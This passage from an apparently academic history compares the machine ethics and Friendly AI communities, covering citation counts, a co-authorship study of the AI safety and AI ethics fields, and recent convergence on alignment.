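| Shulman and colleagues, *Which consequentialism?* (2009) | Abstract | 2 |
| Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) | First 16 pages | 15 |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) | First six pages | 7 |
| Torrance (2012) | Remarks on Friendly AI | 2 |

The Friendly AI papers did cite machine ethicists, so Muehlhauser's complaint about the forum does not apply to them. But citing a work can involve very little engagement with it. Muehlhauser and Helm quoted only three of the 15 works, and they cited in a single sentence four different proposals for machines that learn ethics from cases.

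The count has serious limits. Its numbers are not comparable because they come from passages of very different lengths, and the four works are unrepresentative because they all discuss the other group. The titles of the 17 papers at the 2012 Birmingham symposium are a better guide to ordinary machine ethics, and none of them mentions superintelligence or Friendly AI. A proper test would count all the references in every paper from both groups over several years. It would also have to account for SIAI having published much less in academic journals and books, which left machine ethicists with less to cite.

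Even when members of the two communities read each other's work, they often judged it irrelevant. Sotala and Yampolskiy knew the machine ethics literature but left out papers that seemed too focused on narrow AI, including most discussions of military robots. Allen wrote a commentary on Yudkowsky's 2012 chapter and was unimpressed by it. The groups' limited reading of each other's work therefore looks more like a result of their different problems and forecasts than a separate cause of the divide.

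### Whether the division lasted

A similar division exists between two much larger fields, AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for keywords from each field and used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Only 609 of these, or 9.5 percent, had keywords from both fields, and the rest were counted as pure safety or pure ethics.

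Roytburg and Miller then studied co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field, as were 73.5 percent of those involving a safety researcher and 68.2 percent of those involving an ethics researcher.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because a collaboration between the fields counts against each field separately, but only once in the total. For every 100 such collaborations, the percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of every 591 collaborations, or 83.1 percent, were within a single field. The division is real, since the figure would have been about 50 percent if these authors had chosen partners regardless of field.

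However, this arithmetic works only if the total excludes everyone who has worked on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 percent of the repeat authors as mixed, so the 83.1 percent covers only specialists, who are slightly less than half of the people in the network. But an author with a single keyword from the second list counted as mixed, so many mixed authors may have only touched on the other field.

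Roytburg and Miller also argued that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it was still 86.4 percent when they assigned the labels at random. A few prolific authors link almost any research network, whether or not it is divided. A better sign of separation is that chains of up to five steps connected only 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

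None of this measures machine ethics directly, because "AI ethics" in the study mostly means research on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems that people already use, such as the one in Yudkowsky's example of the biased bank. Machine ethics is at most a small part of that field. Co-authorship also shows who works together, but not who reads or learns from whom.

Still, the newer division involves similar complaints. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, critics of AI safety argue that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Critics of AI ethics reply that calls for justice are often too vague for an engineer to carry out. Wallach and Allen had similarly complained about speculation on distant futures, and Muehlhauser and Helm about moral theories that nobody could specify precisely.

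Machine ethicists have moved closer to alignment, the current name for the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Wallach and Shannon Vallor wrote about it directly in 2020. The 2026 paper *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* combines an old subject of machine ethics, a consequentialist artificial agent, with the newer practice of writing a constitution for an AI model. Elliott Thornley's work has brought the shutdown problem to academic philosophers.

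These few examples do not show that most machine ethicists now work on alignment, but one important reason for working separately has weakened. In 2008 machine ethicists had hospital programs and robots in mind, while Yudkowsky was thinking about an AGI that nobody had built. A language model can now discuss a patient's refusal of treatment and also write software for other AI systems, so both groups have reason to study the same machine.
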